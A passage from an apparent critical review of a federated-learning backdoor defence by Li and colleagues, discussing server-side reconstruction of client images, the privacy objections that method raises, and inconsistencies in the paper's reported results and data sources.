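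The server can try to make up for missing information by reconstructing the clients' data during training. It searches for images that would have produced the gradients it received, and in the experiments it recovers 32 images per round. It also searches the shared model for patterns that push many images into one class, since these may be the attacker's trigger. Li and colleagues report that the additional information made the defence more stable when the target was unknown, and that it achieved "nearly a 70% mitigation" when the trigger was unknown.

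The second figure is hard to interpret because the sentence reporting it also appears in the 2023 technical report, where it describes a different experiment in which the server already knew four pieces of the trigger. One of the two papers may therefore report the figure for the wrong experiment.

Reconstructing clients' images also raises a privacy objection. *Refiner* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats the same technique as an attack that undermines federated learning's privacy guarantees, and proposes a defence against it.

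Li and colleagues reply that the server reconstructs only ambiguous images, then distorts them further and mixes them with artificial ones before using them. This would help protect clients from anyone who later obtained the practice data, but not from the server, which has the images before it distorts them further.

They also point out that many federated systems already use a small shared dataset, and that companies such as Google and Mozilla have testers who accept weaker privacy than ordinary users. Using volunteers' data would avoid the objection for the root data, if that data resembled everyone else's. But the paper is inconsistent about where its own root data came from. The main text describes a random sample of the clients' data, while the appendix describes 200 images the server reconstructed from updates in the first 20 rounds.

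Reconstruction was also easier in these experiments than it would be in many real systems, because each client took a single training step and its update was therefore its gradient multiplied by the learning rate. When clients train for many steps, the server has less direct information about their images. That would improve privacy but leave the server with less to learn from.

Secure aggregation would block the method almost entirely, because of the three thresholds the server could still apply only the activation cap.
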